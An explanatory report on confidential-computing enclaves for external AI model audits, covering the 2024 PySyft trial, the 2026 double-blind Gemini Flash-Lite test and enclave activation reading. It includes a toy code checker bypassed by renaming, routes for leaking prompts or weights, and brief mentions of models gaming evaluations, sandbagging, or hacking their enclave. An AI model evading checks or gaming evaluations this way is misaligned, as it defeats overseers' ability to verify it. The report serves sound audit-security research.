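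Anthropic and the institute each set up a PySyft server on their own computers. Anthropic loaded GPT-2 in place of one of its unreleased models. The institute loaded five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public collection of biology questions and answers, in place of a secret test. Each also supplied mock data for writing the code. The enclave was a third machine, on Microsoft's Azure cloud, with an H100 GPU and AMD's SEV-SNP. GPU enclaves were still in public beta. To connect the three machines, the parties had to change their firewall rules and approve each connection.

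A researcher then wrote the evaluation in Python, using the mock versions, and submitted it with policies on what could go in, what could come out and how the code could run. After Anthropic and the institute had reviewed and signed the code and the policies, the researcher started the run. The two servers sent the model and the questions to the enclave over encrypted connections. The enclave ran GPT-2 on the questions, and only the researcher received the results. The enclave then deleted what remained and shut down.

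| Item | Supplied by | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Model architecture | Anthropic | Both organisations |
| Test questions | UK institute | UK institute |
| Evaluation code | UK institute | Both organisations |
| Results | Produced in the enclave | The researcher who started the run |

These were the rules of the exercise. In reality anyone could download both the model and the questions.

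With no allow-list, the researcher could write any Python code and import outside packages, so the two reviews were the main protection against harmful code. Ideally, each user would also check the attestation report independently. In the trial, services run by NVIDIA and Microsoft verified the reports, although Microsoft was also the cloud operator the enclave was meant to guard against. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues note that anyone could run a verification service and that the two organisations could make their own checks. They don't report whether either did, or whether anyone could rebuild the enclave's software from source.

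### Twenty-eight minutes

Writing, approving and running the evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the model and questions into the enclave, running the code and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, or about 4% of the total, and the rest was human work.

Beers and Toner write that the evaluation took "under two hours" once the model and questions were in the enclave. OpenMined reports 71 seconds for the evaluation and the transfers together. The two accounts are consistent, but two hours is about a hundred times longer. Beers and Toner cite OpenMined's report as their source on the trial, so OpenMined's precise figures are the ones to use. Beers and Toner may have left a generous margin, or someone may have read 1:11 as one hour and 11 minutes.

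The 28 minutes cover only the final session, not the time spent setting up the servers or getting whatever internal permission each organisation needed to take part. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues had planned to measure how long it took to collect approvals, but they give no figure. They had also planned to assess how far the participants trusted the system, but they report only some feedback. People on the call found that the process exposed them to too much technical detail, and wanted something as simple as the lock icon that browsers show for a secure website.

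The small size of the test also partly explains the share of time that people took up. Running five questions through GPT-2 takes almost no computing. Reviewers can approve a script once and let it run on five thousand questions, and the computer might then be busy for far longer than they were. According to Trask, Messing and colleagues, human coordination was still the main bottleneck in 2026, but the ratio from the 2024 trial is weak evidence for that.

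Running a model in an enclave may also slow it more than OpenMined suggested in its report, which gave a slowdown of less than 5% on GPU enclaves. Schambach and colleagues tested a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on the newer H200, paired with Intel processors, and found an overhead of 35% to 63% in the number of words or word-pieces it could produce per second. The overhead was smallest when the model handled many requests at once. Neither set of figures would apply to every evaluation, since Schambach and colleagues used a different setup and short replies.

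### How much the trial proved

Anthropic and the UK institute, which have different interests, agreed on a computation and ran it on a machine that neither had to trust the other to operate. As far as the participants knew, this was new for AI evaluation on H100 enclaves. Unlike in the LinkedIn and Dailymotion audits, the evaluator brought its own questions, and the procedure hid them from the developer. Beers and Toner think this secrecy could let a private auditor treat its questions as intellectual property and build a business on them.

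They also write that the enclave produced certificates proving that it had run only code approved by both sides. The hardware probably proved slightly less, because it measured the software loaded at the start, including PySyft, and the evaluation code arrived later. The guarantee therefore depended on PySyft correctly refusing any code that lacked both approvals. Neither account mentions anyone testing whether the system would block unapproved code, or trying to extract the weights or questions.

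Nobody had much reason to try, as both were public. OpenMined accepts this limit. Its retrospective, *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, reports that the trial gave useful feedback but missed the central milestone of protecting two organisations' real secrets.

The researcher could see GPT-2's full architecture, which did no harm because it was already public. With a closed model, exposing the architecture would have been the most immediate problem, because it would reveal the developer's trade secret. OpenMined suggested letting researchers describe the operations they want without seeing the model's full code, possibly with NNsight, a Python library for experiments on a model's internals. It had not built this for the trial.

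Bucknall and colleagues list the visible architecture as a significant limitation, along with the trial's restriction to benchmarking, which means running a set of questions and recording the answers. No one looked at activations, steered the model or fine-tuned it. Such studies might have been possible, since the researcher could write any Python code, but the reviewers would have had to judge much more complicated outputs.

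An evaluator would also want to know whether the developer had loaded the right model. Attestation can confirm which software is running, but a developer could give that software the weights of a better-behaved model than the one it sells. Beers and Toner mention protection against such a swap only as a possible feature of future setups.

They are more confident about size, writing that the largest models will need a lot of engineering but that "the foundational research challenges have already been addressed". OpenMined's own list of future work is less reassuring. GPT-2 fits on one GPU, but the largest models need many, and the H100 does not protect the direct links between GPUs. Newer Blackwell GPUs encrypt those links, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), but encryption hides only the content of the traffic. OpenMined warned that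 the timing of the traffic could still reveal proprietary information about a model, and said researchers had yet to address this problem.

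## The 2026 double-blind test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite

In July and August 2026, Google DeepMind let two external evaluators test one of its closed models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, on questions that Google was not supposed to see. The tests ran in a secure enclave on Google's cloud, and PySyft handled the submissions and approvals. AVERI (the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute), a non-profit launched in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, ran the first test. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the second. Both the model and the questions were confidential, whereas the 2024 trial had used a public model and public questions.

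The partners call this a double-blind evaluation because the evaluator cannot see the weights and the developer cannot see the questions. Nearly everything known about the test comes from people who took part. *Double Blind Evals*, the technical report by Trask and colleagues, has 30 authors, half of whom list Google as an affiliation.

The partners also call the test a world first, which is true in a narrow sense. MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, already had a similar arrangement for medicine. *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the consortium's MedPerf platform can test medical AI models on patient data without exposing the data or the model's code. Trask and colleagues cite that work and limit their own claim to closed models of the "frontier class". Even that label is generous for Flash-Lite, which Google described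 at its release in July 2025 as the fastest and cheapest of the Gemini 2.5 family, and which was a year old by the time of the test. But its weights really were secret, because Google had never released them.

### The two sets of questions

AVERI's prompts came from AILuminate, MLCommons' safety benchmark, which checks whether a model gives harmful answers. MLCommons (2026) describes a collection of 24,000 prompts written by people, covering 12 kinds of hazard, with reserve sets to replace the prompts in use when they become less effective. AVERI used reserve prompts that no model had processed. AVERI staff had helped define the hazards through MLCommons' working groups, but MLCommons did not share the prompts widely within those groups.

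| | AVERI | Singapore's institute |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the questions | AILuminate's reserve set | The institute's own private set |
| Subjects | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons; cyberattacks; hate speech; self-harm; violent crime | Drawing out harmful content in Singapore's context |
| Who graded the answers | AVERI staff | Not stated |
| Number of prompts | Not published | Not published |
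| Scores | Not published | Not published |

AVERI encrypted its prompts before sending them and decrypted the answers afterwards. It then gave Google a confidential, mostly qualitative report with some small-scale figures, according to MINT Research's digest *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), which summarises AVERI's own account by Carly Tryens. Because the report was confidential, the public learned how the test worked but not how safely the model behaved.

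Much less is known about the Singapore test. OpenMined adds only that Google could not see the institute's prompts or the model's answers. Trask and colleagues describe the hardware for AVERI's run but don't say whether the institute used the same set-up, though it probably did.

### Why the partners wanted more than a promise

An evaluator could have sent the same prompts through Google's API under a contract that barred Google from keeping them. In Google DeepMind's announcement of the pilot, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write that contracts and no-logging rules have long kept outside test prompts confidential. Trask and colleagues, who include all three, worry more about accidents, such as a log file that someone forgot to exclude ending up in the next model's training data.

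There is decent evidence that this happens with benchmarks in general. Trask and colleagues say one study found strong signs of leaked test data in roughly half of 31 models, but MINT Research checked the study's abstract and found "substantial instances" and no fraction. Trask and colleagues also cite a 2026 study in which leaked questions raised scores, especially in larger models. Neither study is about private questions that leaked through an API.

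*Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) gives more direct evidence about broken promises. ZDR stands for zero data retention, a provider's commitment not to keep what customers send. In November 2026 the security company Dragos reported signs of privacy failures at several companies that run models for customers, affecting some requests that had asked for ZDR. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many such companies, then withdrew 125 endpoints from its ZDR options. These incidents show that such promises can fail, but not that Google has broken one.

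Hiding the questions doesn't prevent selective reporting. Trask and colleagues also mention a developer, identified by MINT Research as Meta, that tested 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published only the best result. A developer could do the same in an enclave without seeing the questions, unless the evaluator limited the number of runs or insisted on publishing every result.

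### The protocol as designed

The procedure in *Double Blind Evals* has seven steps:

1. The developer gathers the weights and the inference code, which turns a prompt into an answer. The evaluator gathers its questions and any code for analysing the answers.
2. One of them rents the enclave and starts it.
3. Each party asks the enclave for a signed report on the software it is running, and checks it.
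4. If the two sets of code have to fit together closely, each party uploads a mock version of its model or benchmark for the other to practise on. If the model has a standard interface, it is enough to name the interface.
5. Each party uploads its real assets and its code, with any secret parts of the code blacked out for the other side.
6. Each party reads the other's redacted code, along with a confirmation that the hidden parts call only operations on an agreed allow-list. It then approves or refuses.
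7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and sends the result to whichever party or parties they chose in advance.

The last three steps are meant to solve a problem left over from 2024, when both organisations had to read all the code. Google would not want to show AVERI the inference code because it contains Gemini's architecture, which is a trade secret. AVERI would not want to send its questions into code it couldn't read.

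### Approving code that nobody else can read

Trask and colleagues observe that a secret program is built from publicly known operations. A language model multiplies large grids of numbers, adds them and applies a few simple functions. Every competitor has these operations, which are in open-source libraries such as PyTorch and JAX. Google wants to hide which operations it uses, in what order and at what size.

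AVERI can check the operations on the allow-list without knowing the order in which they run. If each operation only reads numbers from the enclave's memory, computes something and writes the result back to the same memory, no sequence of them can send anything out of the enclave. A library called syft-restrict does the checking when a party submits its code.

A toy version of such a checker takes a few lines of Python. It is an invented illustration and far simpler than syft-restrict:

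```python
import ast

ALLOWED = {"matmul", "add", "relu"}

def passes(hidden_code):
    tree = ast.parse(hidden_code)      # read the code without running it
    calls = [n for n in ast.walk(tree) if isinstance(n, ast.Call)]
    return all(getattr(c.func, "id", None) in ALLOWED for c in calls)

passes("h = relu(matmul(x, a)); y = add(x, matmul(h, b))")   # True
passes("h = relu(matmul(x, a)); send(x)")                    # False
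passes("add = send; add(x)")                                 # True, wrongly
```

Here `x` is the evaluator's prompt, converted to numbers, and `a` and `b` are weights. The function `matmul` multiplies two grids of numbers, and `relu` replaces negative numbers with zero. The first piece of hidden code is a small but realistic part of a neural network. The evaluator would see a black bar and the answer `True`. The second piece would send the prompt away, but the checker rejects it because `send` isn't on the list.

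The third piece gets past a checker that looks only at names, because it gives `send` the name `add` and then calls it under that name. A serious checker has to forbid renaming and every other trick that Python allows, or else run the hidden code where `send` doesn't exist. The list also has to name individual operations, not whole libraries, since PyTorch includes functions that save files and communicate with other machines. The protection therefore depends on both the checker and the list. Trask and colleagues do not report any attempt to get bad code past syft-restrict.

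Even a perfect checker would not stop prompts from leaking through the agreed result. If Google received the model's answers, its hidden code could copy the prompts into them using only permitted arithmetic. In AVERI's test, only AVERI could decrypt the answers, so such copying would have just sent AVERI its own prompts back.

The risk is greater when the evaluator hides code, because the evaluator receives the result. Hidden analysis code with access to the weights could add zero to each of them and return them as "scores", even though `add` looks harmless. Trask and colleagues therefore want a stricter list of permitted operations for evaluators, limited to those that neither use the network nor leak the developer's intellectual property, but they don't provide one. The developer could also keep the weights out of the evaluator's reach and pass it only the model's answers, but then the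 evaluator could study only those answers.

The check also can't establish that the hidden code belongs to the model on sale. A filter that recognises dangerous questions and makes the model refuse them would also pass, because it too is ordinary arithmetic. AVERI could have looked for this by sending harmless questions to both the enclave and the public version of Flash-Lite and comparing the answers, though this might have missed a filter aimed only at dangerous questions. None of the accounts mentions such a comparison.

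### What the pilot left out

The enclave was a virtual machine on Google Cloud with Intel's TDX protection and a single NVIDIA H100 graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. It ran PySyft, NVIDIA's attestation software and Google's own libraries for running Gemini. Trask and colleagues acknowledge three differences between this system and their design. The following table lists those three and a fourth.

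| Design | Pilot |
|---|---|
| Each party can read the other's code, or syft-restrict has checked the hidden parts | Some of Google's code was neither open to inspection nor on an allow-list |
| Anyone can rebuild the software above the chip's firmware and compare hashes | Outsiders could not reproduce the builds of the operating system |
| Each party checks the attestation report itself, with no central service | Google's services signed and verified the report |
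| The evaluator receives aggregate scores | AVERI received the answers and graded them |

The fourth difference did Google little harm. Anyone could already buy answers from Flash-Lite, so AVERI learned nothing about the model that a customer couldn't. Google might have minded more if the model had been unreleased. The arrangement also meant that AVERI graded the answers outside the enclave, so it probably had little or no code to hide. If so, the pilot did not test the evaluator's half of the redaction scheme.

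The missing allow-list is the most serious gap. The design depends on the developer being able to write its inference code using only open-source operations. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* records that the company trained the model on its own TPU chips, using the open-source JAX and its own Pathways system. To run the model on an NVIDIA chip, the team used Google's model server and runtime libraries. Removing the proprietary parts would have taken too much engineering for this project, so the team left them in. As a result, "not all code could be inspected or allowlisted".

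Trask and colleagues don't say how much code this was. The amount hardly matters for the security argument, which works only if every operation is on the list. In the toy example, Google's code would call something like `fast_layer`, whose contents AVERI can't read. The checker would refuse this call, but the partners allowed such code in the pilot.

A block on network connections might have stopped such code from sending data out, but it is unknown whether the enclave had one. The model server did not need a network connection to answer prompts, because it communicated through Unix domain sockets, which connect programs on the same machine.

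The operating system was Google's Confidential Space. Google publishes its source code and expected hashes, and an outside party has validated the build process. But each build includes private signing keys that outsiders don't have, so nobody else can compile the source and produce the same file. An evaluator can confirm that the enclave runs the build Google published, but has to rely on Google and the outside validator to know what that build contains.

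### When the model's owner also runs the cloud

Enclaves were invented for customers who don't trust their cloud company. According to Trask and colleagues, these customers can rely on an enclave if they believe the cloud company and the chip maker are unlikely to collude against them. In this pilot, Google wasn't supposed to see the questions, but it owned the model, ran the cloud, built the operating system, wrote the uninspected code and vouched for the attestation report.

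A dishonest Google could have added a line to its proprietary code that copied out the prompts, and the attestation report would still have been genuine. It could also have changed the operating system, and no outsider could have rebuilt the system to expose the change. Or its verification service could have approved a machine that should have failed. None of these obviously requires Intel's or NVIDIA's help, so the argument about collusion doesn't carry over from the design to the pilot, at least as far as AVERI's questions are concerned.

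The 2024 trial had a milder form of this problem. Microsoft ran the cloud and helped verify the attestation reports, but Anthropic played the part of the model's owner. Microsoft's assurances had some credibility because it was a third party with no particular use for the UK institute's questions. Google's assurances are less credible because the machine was supposed to keep secrets from Google itself.

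An evaluator could ask for the test to run on another company's cloud, but Google would then have to send its weights to a competitor's data centre and trust the enclave to protect them. Trask and colleagues say developers want to keep their weights within their own infrastructure. The more practical fixes are probably the ones the authors leave to future work: builds that outsiders can reproduce, a verification path that doesn't run through Google, and inference code without proprietary parts.

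Still, AVERI's questions were much safer than they would have been in an ordinary API call, where Google receives prompts in readable form and one careless log setting could expose them. To read them in the enclave, someone at Google would have had to deliberately subvert the company's own software, and would have gained only an early look at a modest safety test of an old model, with a score nobody was going to publish. The pilot therefore protected fairly well against accidental leakage into training data, but gave much weaker protection against a developer determined to cheat.

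### "Cannot see"

Google's announcement of 27 August made no such distinction. Isaac and colleagues wrote that Google could "cryptographically verify" that the questions and the model both stayed private, and that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". They did not mention any of the gaps, although the technical report they linked to did. OpenMined also wrote that Google DeepMind could not see the prompts and responses.

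The partners disclosed the problems in the technical report released on the day of the announcement, according to MINT Research, and repeated the disclosure in the November version of the paper. But they put it in the discussion near the end of the eight-page report, while promising "cryptographic guarantees" in the abstract. "Cannot see" is a fair description of the design, but it would have been more accurate to write that during the pilot Google had no routine way to see the prompts and that nobody outside the company could fully confirm this.

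According to Trask and colleagues, the team told AVERI about the proprietary code, and AVERI accepted the overall set-up. Its acceptance carries some weight because AVERI specialises in auditing AI companies and was free to refuse. Brundage has said that AVERI took no compensation for the work. Its policy is to refuse money from frontier AI companies, though it accepts API credits from several of them, including Google DeepMind. If AVERI found the remaining risk tolerable for these prompts, other evaluators might reasonably do the same with prompts of similar value.

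AVERI consented to the gaps, but it was also a partner in the project and wanted it to succeed, so its consent doesn't show that others would find them acceptable. The AILuminate prompts belonged to MLCommons. Trask and colleagues don't record whether MLCommons or Singapore's institute also accepted the gaps, though both had staff among the authors. Isaac and colleagues expect the method to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies. A government with classified questions would have more to lose than AVERI did, and Google would have more reason to want to see the questions.

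New rules on AI audits call for security and privacy but don't specify how to provide them. One is an Illinois law that AVERI endorsed. From January 2028, it will require large developers to commission independent audits every year and publish summaries. Tryens thinks the pilot shows that policymakers can be ambitious in requiring deep access. The pilot is better evidence that audits can protect confidentiality than that deep access is workable, since AVERI's access wasn't deep.

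### Prompts in, answers out

AVERI could send prompts, read the answers and grade them. This is black-box access, which any paying Google customer has. The enclave added privacy for the questions, which allowed AVERI to use prompts that MLCommons would have been reluctant to send through an API.

Nobody read the model's activations, steered it or fine-tuned it. Trask and colleagues themselves mention probing, steering and audits of token probabilities as work for which evaluators need the weights. The pilot offered none of these. A team looking for a hidden capability could have studied transcripts, as the blue team in the sandbagging game did first, but could not have done the further training that restored the hidden skill in that game.

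The enclave could in principle allow deeper studies, since PySyft can run any code that both parties approve, including code that records activations. But Google's model server took in prompts and returned text, and an evaluator who wanted more would have needed Google to open up the proprietary code that it had just declined to rewrite. The reviewers' job would also have been harder, because activations reveal far more about a model than its answers do.

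Trask and colleagues speculate that the enclave could also help test models that are good at hacking. They write that if a model tried to change its own weights or the software around it, the enclave's hash would no longer match and the machine would halt at once. That doesn't follow from the mechanism they describe, which measures software as it loads. A model that broke into the running system could presumably change the software afterwards, just as an administrator with remote login could. To catch this, the enclave would have to keep measuring itself during the test.

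### From one GPU to many

Flash-Lite fitted on one H100, but the largest models are too big to do so. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up 2,000 gigabytes, which would fill the memory of 25 H100s before counting the extra memory needed to run it. Trask and colleagues expect frontier models to grow past that size, and they name clusters of many machines with encrypted connections as the next milestone.

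More machines would also make the allow-list harder to write. On one GPU, the rule can simply forbid hidden code from sending data anywhere. A model spread over 25 GPUs has to pass data between them at every layer, over a network if they are in different machines. The list would have to allow this traffic while guaranteeing that data goes only to other enclaves that have passed the same checks. The code that splits a model efficiently across machines is also likely to be proprietary, so the part of Google's software that AVERI couldn't inspect might well grow.

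Nobody has published how long the Gemini evaluation took or how much the enclave slowed it down. The overhead of less than 5% that Trask and colleagues quote comes from NVIDIA's measurements of the H100, not from the pilot. They say the main burden was legal agreements and code review, which a larger model would not necessarily increase. If an evaluator wanted Google to finish the allow-list first, Google would have to do engineering that the team judged too much even for a model that fits on one chip.

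## Reading a model's activations inside an enclave

The evaluators of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite could send prompts and read answers but could not look inside the model. By June 2026, Pour Demain, a Brussels AI policy think tank, had shown that software for studying a model's internals can also run in an enclave. The software was vllm-lens, a library from the UK AI Security Institute. Pour Demain used it with GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters, running on eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs.

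A company called Tinfoil supplied the enclave, and most of the public detail comes from its staff. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) presents the demonstration partly as an advertisement for Tinfoil's product. Alejandro Tlaie did the research at Pour Demain and moved to OpenMined in September 2026. His earlier paper, *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025), examined how outsiders could safely go beyond black-box tests of general-purpose AI.

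### How vllm-lens reads a model

Ko and Chen (2026), in *vLLM Hook v0*, describe vLLM as a major open-source library for running language models that gives users little control over a model's internals. The UK institute's plugin adds some of that control. Its announcement, *vLLM-Lens*, explains what happens to a request:

1. The researcher sends a prompt with an extra instruction, such as to return the activations at layer 40 or to steer the model at layer 20.
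2. The plugin attaches hooks to the model. These are small pieces of Python code that run as the model finishes a layer.
3. vLLM processes many requests together, so the hook works out which word-pieces belong to this one. It copies or changes only their activations.
4. The hook moves the copies to the CPU's memory and compresses them.
5. The plugin returns them to the researcher along with the model's answer.

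The last step is harmless when researchers have their own copy of an open model, but in an audit of a closed model it would give them the raw internals that the developer wants to protect.

The institute built the library partly because some behaviour appears only in very large models. The announcement cites research that found that GLM-5, the predecessor of GLM-5.1, gamed its evaluations and smaller models did not. In a test outside any enclave, vllm-lens applied three lie-detection probes to GLM-5 on 371 samples in under six minutes, using 20 H100 GPUs. McCann-Sayles and Verma report only timings from the enclave, not any findings by Pour Demain about GLM-5.1's behaviour.

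### Signals without the weights

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, proposes adding two things to the enclave. One is a standard interface through which evaluators can request measurements of the model without receiving its weights. The other is a controlled exit that checks and limits what leaves. According to McCann-Sayles and Verma, Pour Demain's white paper lists four functions. The published version of vllm-lens offers two of them, activation capture and steering, but lacks the other two:

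- **Expert-routing analysis** applies to models such as GLM that divide their layers into many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few at a time. GLM-5 uses about 40 billion of its 744 billion parameters for each word-piece, according to *GLM-5*. An evaluator could check whether questions about weapons go to particular experts.
- **Input gradients** measure how strongly the output would respond to a small change in each part of the prompt.

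The library also works only on the residual stream, the running set of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. Researchers can write more hooks, but McCann-Sayles and Verma don't say whether Pour Demain did.

Keeping the weights file inside the enclave is not enough, because an evaluator may be able to calculate weights from these signals. Take a tiny piece of a model that multiplies two inputs by two secret weights and adds the results:

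y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Suppose a layer computes y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. If the inputs (1, 0) give 3 and the inputs (0, 1) give 5, the weights must be 3 and 5. A single gradient reveals both weights, because the gradient of y with respect to its inputs is (w₁, w₂). Real layers have thousands of inputs and include steps that are harder to reverse, but Charnock and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that activations and gradients could help someone recover internal parameters, or even the weights.

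### What a limit on the exit can guarantee

The ICML paper's abstract describes a formal threat model (a precise statement of what an attacker can do) and an exit that "bounds extraction risk". It doesn't give the attacker's assumed powers, a theorem or a numerical limit on leakage, so the claim that the exit bounds the risk is hard to assess. However, a standard counting argument shows what a limit of this kind could achieve.

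Let W be the weights and Y everything that leaves through the exit. If the exit releases at most B bits in total, then

I(W; Y) ≤ H(Y) ≤ B

Here I(W; Y) is the amount of information Y carries about W, and H(Y) is the total information in Y. Whatever code the evaluator runs, Y cannot carry more than B bits of information about the weights.

At one byte per weight, a model the size of GLM-5.1 takes up 744 gigabytes. If the enclave let out one megabyte of data a day, copying the weights would take about 2,000 years unless they could be greatly compressed. Raw activations take up much more space than a probe's scores. A hypothetical model with 80 layers and 6,000 two-byte numbers per layer produces about a megabyte of activations per token. After 744,000 tokens, or several hundred long answers, the evaluator would have received as much data as the weights contain. A probe that returned one two-byte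 score per token would have released only 1.5 megabytes over the same text.

The argument holds only if nothing leaves by another route, such as a flaw in the enclave or the timing of its traffic. The exit must also keep a single total for everyone who might cooperate, because two evaluators could otherwise each take half of the weights and combine the halves.

Even a perfect limit on the volume of results would not protect every secret, because the number of layers in a model fits in one byte and a short sentence could describe a valuable training trick. Somebody would still have to check the content of the results. The paper describes three ways to deploy the system, each spreading trust differently among those involved.

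Its abstract calls the enclave hardware "production-ready" but adds that the interface still has to be built and tested. McCann-Sayles and Verma write that Pour Demain's technical brief also demonstrates the access controls and governance layer. They don't describe the rules that layer enforced or any attempt to get around them.

### Why the hooks made the enclave slower

McCann-Sayles and Verma report that the enclave slowed GLM-5.1 by 33% to 38% when the hooks were attached. They put the usual cost of running a model in an enclave at about 5% to 7%. The difference comes from the way the CPU sends work to the GPU:

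1. The GPU waits for the CPU to send it commands, and producing one word-piece takes hundreds of them.
2. To save time, vLLM does a practice run when it starts and records the commands, as *Breaking the Ice* (2026) explains. The recording is called a CUDA graph. The CPU can then tell the GPU to replay the whole sequence with a single command.
3. A replay repeats only the work done on the GPU. The hooks are Python code that runs on the CPU, so they would never run during a replay. vllm-lens therefore switches the recordings off, and the CPU has to send every command separately. Programmers call this eager mode.
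4. In an enclave, every command goes through an encrypted channel, which adds a delay. Without a recording, the system incurs this delay hundreds of times per word-piece.

Tinfoil's timings separate the effect of the hooks from the effect of eager mode:

| How the model ran | Outside the enclave | Inside the enclave | Slowdown from the enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded commands, no hooks | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% (GLM: 6.7%) |
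| Eager mode, no hooks | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| Eager mode with vllm-lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% (GLM: 33.4%) |

McCann-Sayles and Verma list GLM's percentages separately, so the times in seconds seem to come from another model, which they don't name. If so, the 33% figure is for GLM-5.1 and the 38% figure is for the other model.

Eager mode alone produced nearly all of the extra slowdown, so the hooks added little. The remaining five percentage points may be partly noise, because outside the enclave the model ran slightly faster with the hooks than without them, and the extra work can't have sped it up. The account doesn't mention repeated runs.

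*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, by two researchers at Confidential.ai, supports the explanation with measurements on a newer GPU, the B200. Each command took about 12 microseconds longer in the enclave. In the researchers' test program, which sent about 181 commands per step, the enclave made each step take 2.41 times as long in eager mode but only 1.04 times as long with a recording. At 12 microseconds each, the delays on 181 commands would account for about 2.2 of the 3.7 milliseconds that the enclave added to each step in eager mode.

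They also tested a different program for running language models and found a slowdown of 35% to 39% in eager mode on one GPU. This is close to Tinfoil's result, although part of the slowdown came from the program waiting for each new token to reach the CPU. Recordings and software patches reduced the slowdown to less than 1%.

### The full cost for an evaluator

Tinfoil's percentages compare eager mode inside the enclave with eager mode outside it. A developer's ordinary service would use recordings and no enclave. The time in the table rises almost fivefold from that baseline, from 0.445 to 2.168 seconds. Most of the increase comes from switching off the recordings, which would also happen without an enclave.

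The slowdown would probably be smaller in a large evaluation. When the GPU works on many prompts at once, each command gives it more to do, so the delay between commands matters less. According to the vllm-lens announcement, the library ran only about 20% slower than plain vLLM when it processed 1,000 prompts with a 30-billion-parameter model outside an enclave. McCann-Sayles and Verma don't state how many prompts they processed together.

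Even a fivefold slowdown might be acceptable for an occasional audit. An evaluation that normally takes two hours would take ten, which is inconvenient but still short compared with the weeks evaluators may need for their work as a whole. The same slowdown would be harder to accept for a method that needs millions of runs, such as an automated search for prompts that trigger a hidden behaviour.

Better software could remove much of the slowdown. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest using eager mode only for the layers with hooks and recordings for the others. *Language Model Security Modules* (2026) describes a system for defending models in use, which adds an operation that copies activations to a fixed place in the GPU's memory. Because the operation runs on the GPU, vLLM can include it in the recording and repeat it in every replay. The GPU also checks that the activations were copied, and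 if they were not, the user gets a refusal instead of an answer. A similar check could assure an evaluator that nobody had silently switched off the measurements.

The activations would still have to reach the CPU unless the probe also ran on the GPU. On the B200, encrypted transfers ran at about 10 gigabytes per second. At that speed, the imaginary model's megabyte of activations per word-piece would take about a tenth of a millisecond to transfer, so moving the data need not be a serious obstacle.

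OpenMined's *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy‑Enhancing Technologies* (2026), the page for a November event it held with Pour Demain, advertises "5–7% extra inference time" on a 744-billion-parameter model. This matches Tinfoil's figure for ordinary use. The event was about giving evaluators more than API access, so readers could easily mistake the figure for the overhead of reading activations, which was 33% in the June account.

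### An open model has no weights to steal

The demonstration used a model about 100 times the size of the 8-billion-parameter Llama that Schambach and colleagues had tested in an enclave. It also used eight GPUs instead of one, a step towards testing the largest models. But all eight were probably in one machine, and the H200 is from the same generation as the H100, so it probably also leaves the direct links between GPUs unencrypted. Someone with physical access to the machine might be able to intercept activations as they pass between GPUs. On eight B200s with encrypted links, the Confidential.ai researchers measured a total slowdown of about 3% when the software was well configured.

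Anyone can download GLM-5.1, so the demonstration, like the 2024 trial, had no secret weights to protect. It is good evidence that researchers can read activations in an enclave with tolerable overhead, but almost no evidence that the exit would stop a hostile evaluator or that a company with a closed model would accept the arrangement.

McCann-Sayles and Verma also write that auditors can know they are testing the correct weights. With an open model, an auditor can compare the hash of the public file with the hash of the file in the enclave. A closed model has no public file, so the developer would have to commit to a hash of the weights it uses in its product, and the auditor would need some way to check that the product uses those weights.

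A closed developer would also worry about revealing its model's architecture. A researcher using vllm-lens has to name the layers to read, and the length of each list of activations shows how wide the model is. Trask and colleagues list software that masks the architecture as part of the next milestone for double-blind evaluations. This software would have to give layers neutral labels and might also have to return only finished results. That would make exploratory research harder, because researchers often have to look at raw activations before they know which summary would be useful.

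The demonstration could influence policy in Europe before anyone settles these questions. *A Blueprint for a Secure EU AI Audit Ecosystem* proposes starting with voluntary pilots and making audits mandatory once the pilots have shown that they are feasible. At the November event, the organisers planned to present a proposal for a European pilot and then hold a discussion with European Commission officials. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes a gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what organisations have put in place. To narrow that gap, a European pilot would need a developer willing to load a closed model into the enclave and a team allowed to test the enclave's security by trying to steal the model.

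## The National Deep Inference Fabric: running outside code on shared open models

Anyone can download GLM-5.1, but few university groups own eight H200 GPUs, the hardware Pour Demain used to run it. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) runs large open models on publicly funded computers and lets researchers read and change the models' activations from a laptop. According to NDIF, a team at Northeastern University in Boston develops the service with a grant from the US National Science Foundation. The Delta supercomputer at the University of Illinois provides the computing power.

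*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 184 interpretability papers to show why researchers needed the service. Of the papers since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%. Much better open models came out during that period, but the largest are hard to run. A model with 530 billion parameters fills about a terabyte of GPU memory, so researchers have to spread it over several machines and adapt their code to run that way. This difficulty may not be the whole explanation, since small models are also easier to understand in detail.

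### From a laptop to layer 16

Researchers write experiments for NDIF with NNsight, a Python library from the same team. The paper illustrates it with an experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smaller models on the service. This is an adapted version:

```python
with model.trace("The truth is the", remote=True):
    block = model.model.layers[16].mlp.down_proj
    block.input[:, -1, [394, 5490, 8929]] = 10
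    winner = model.lm_head.output[0, -1].argmax().save()
```

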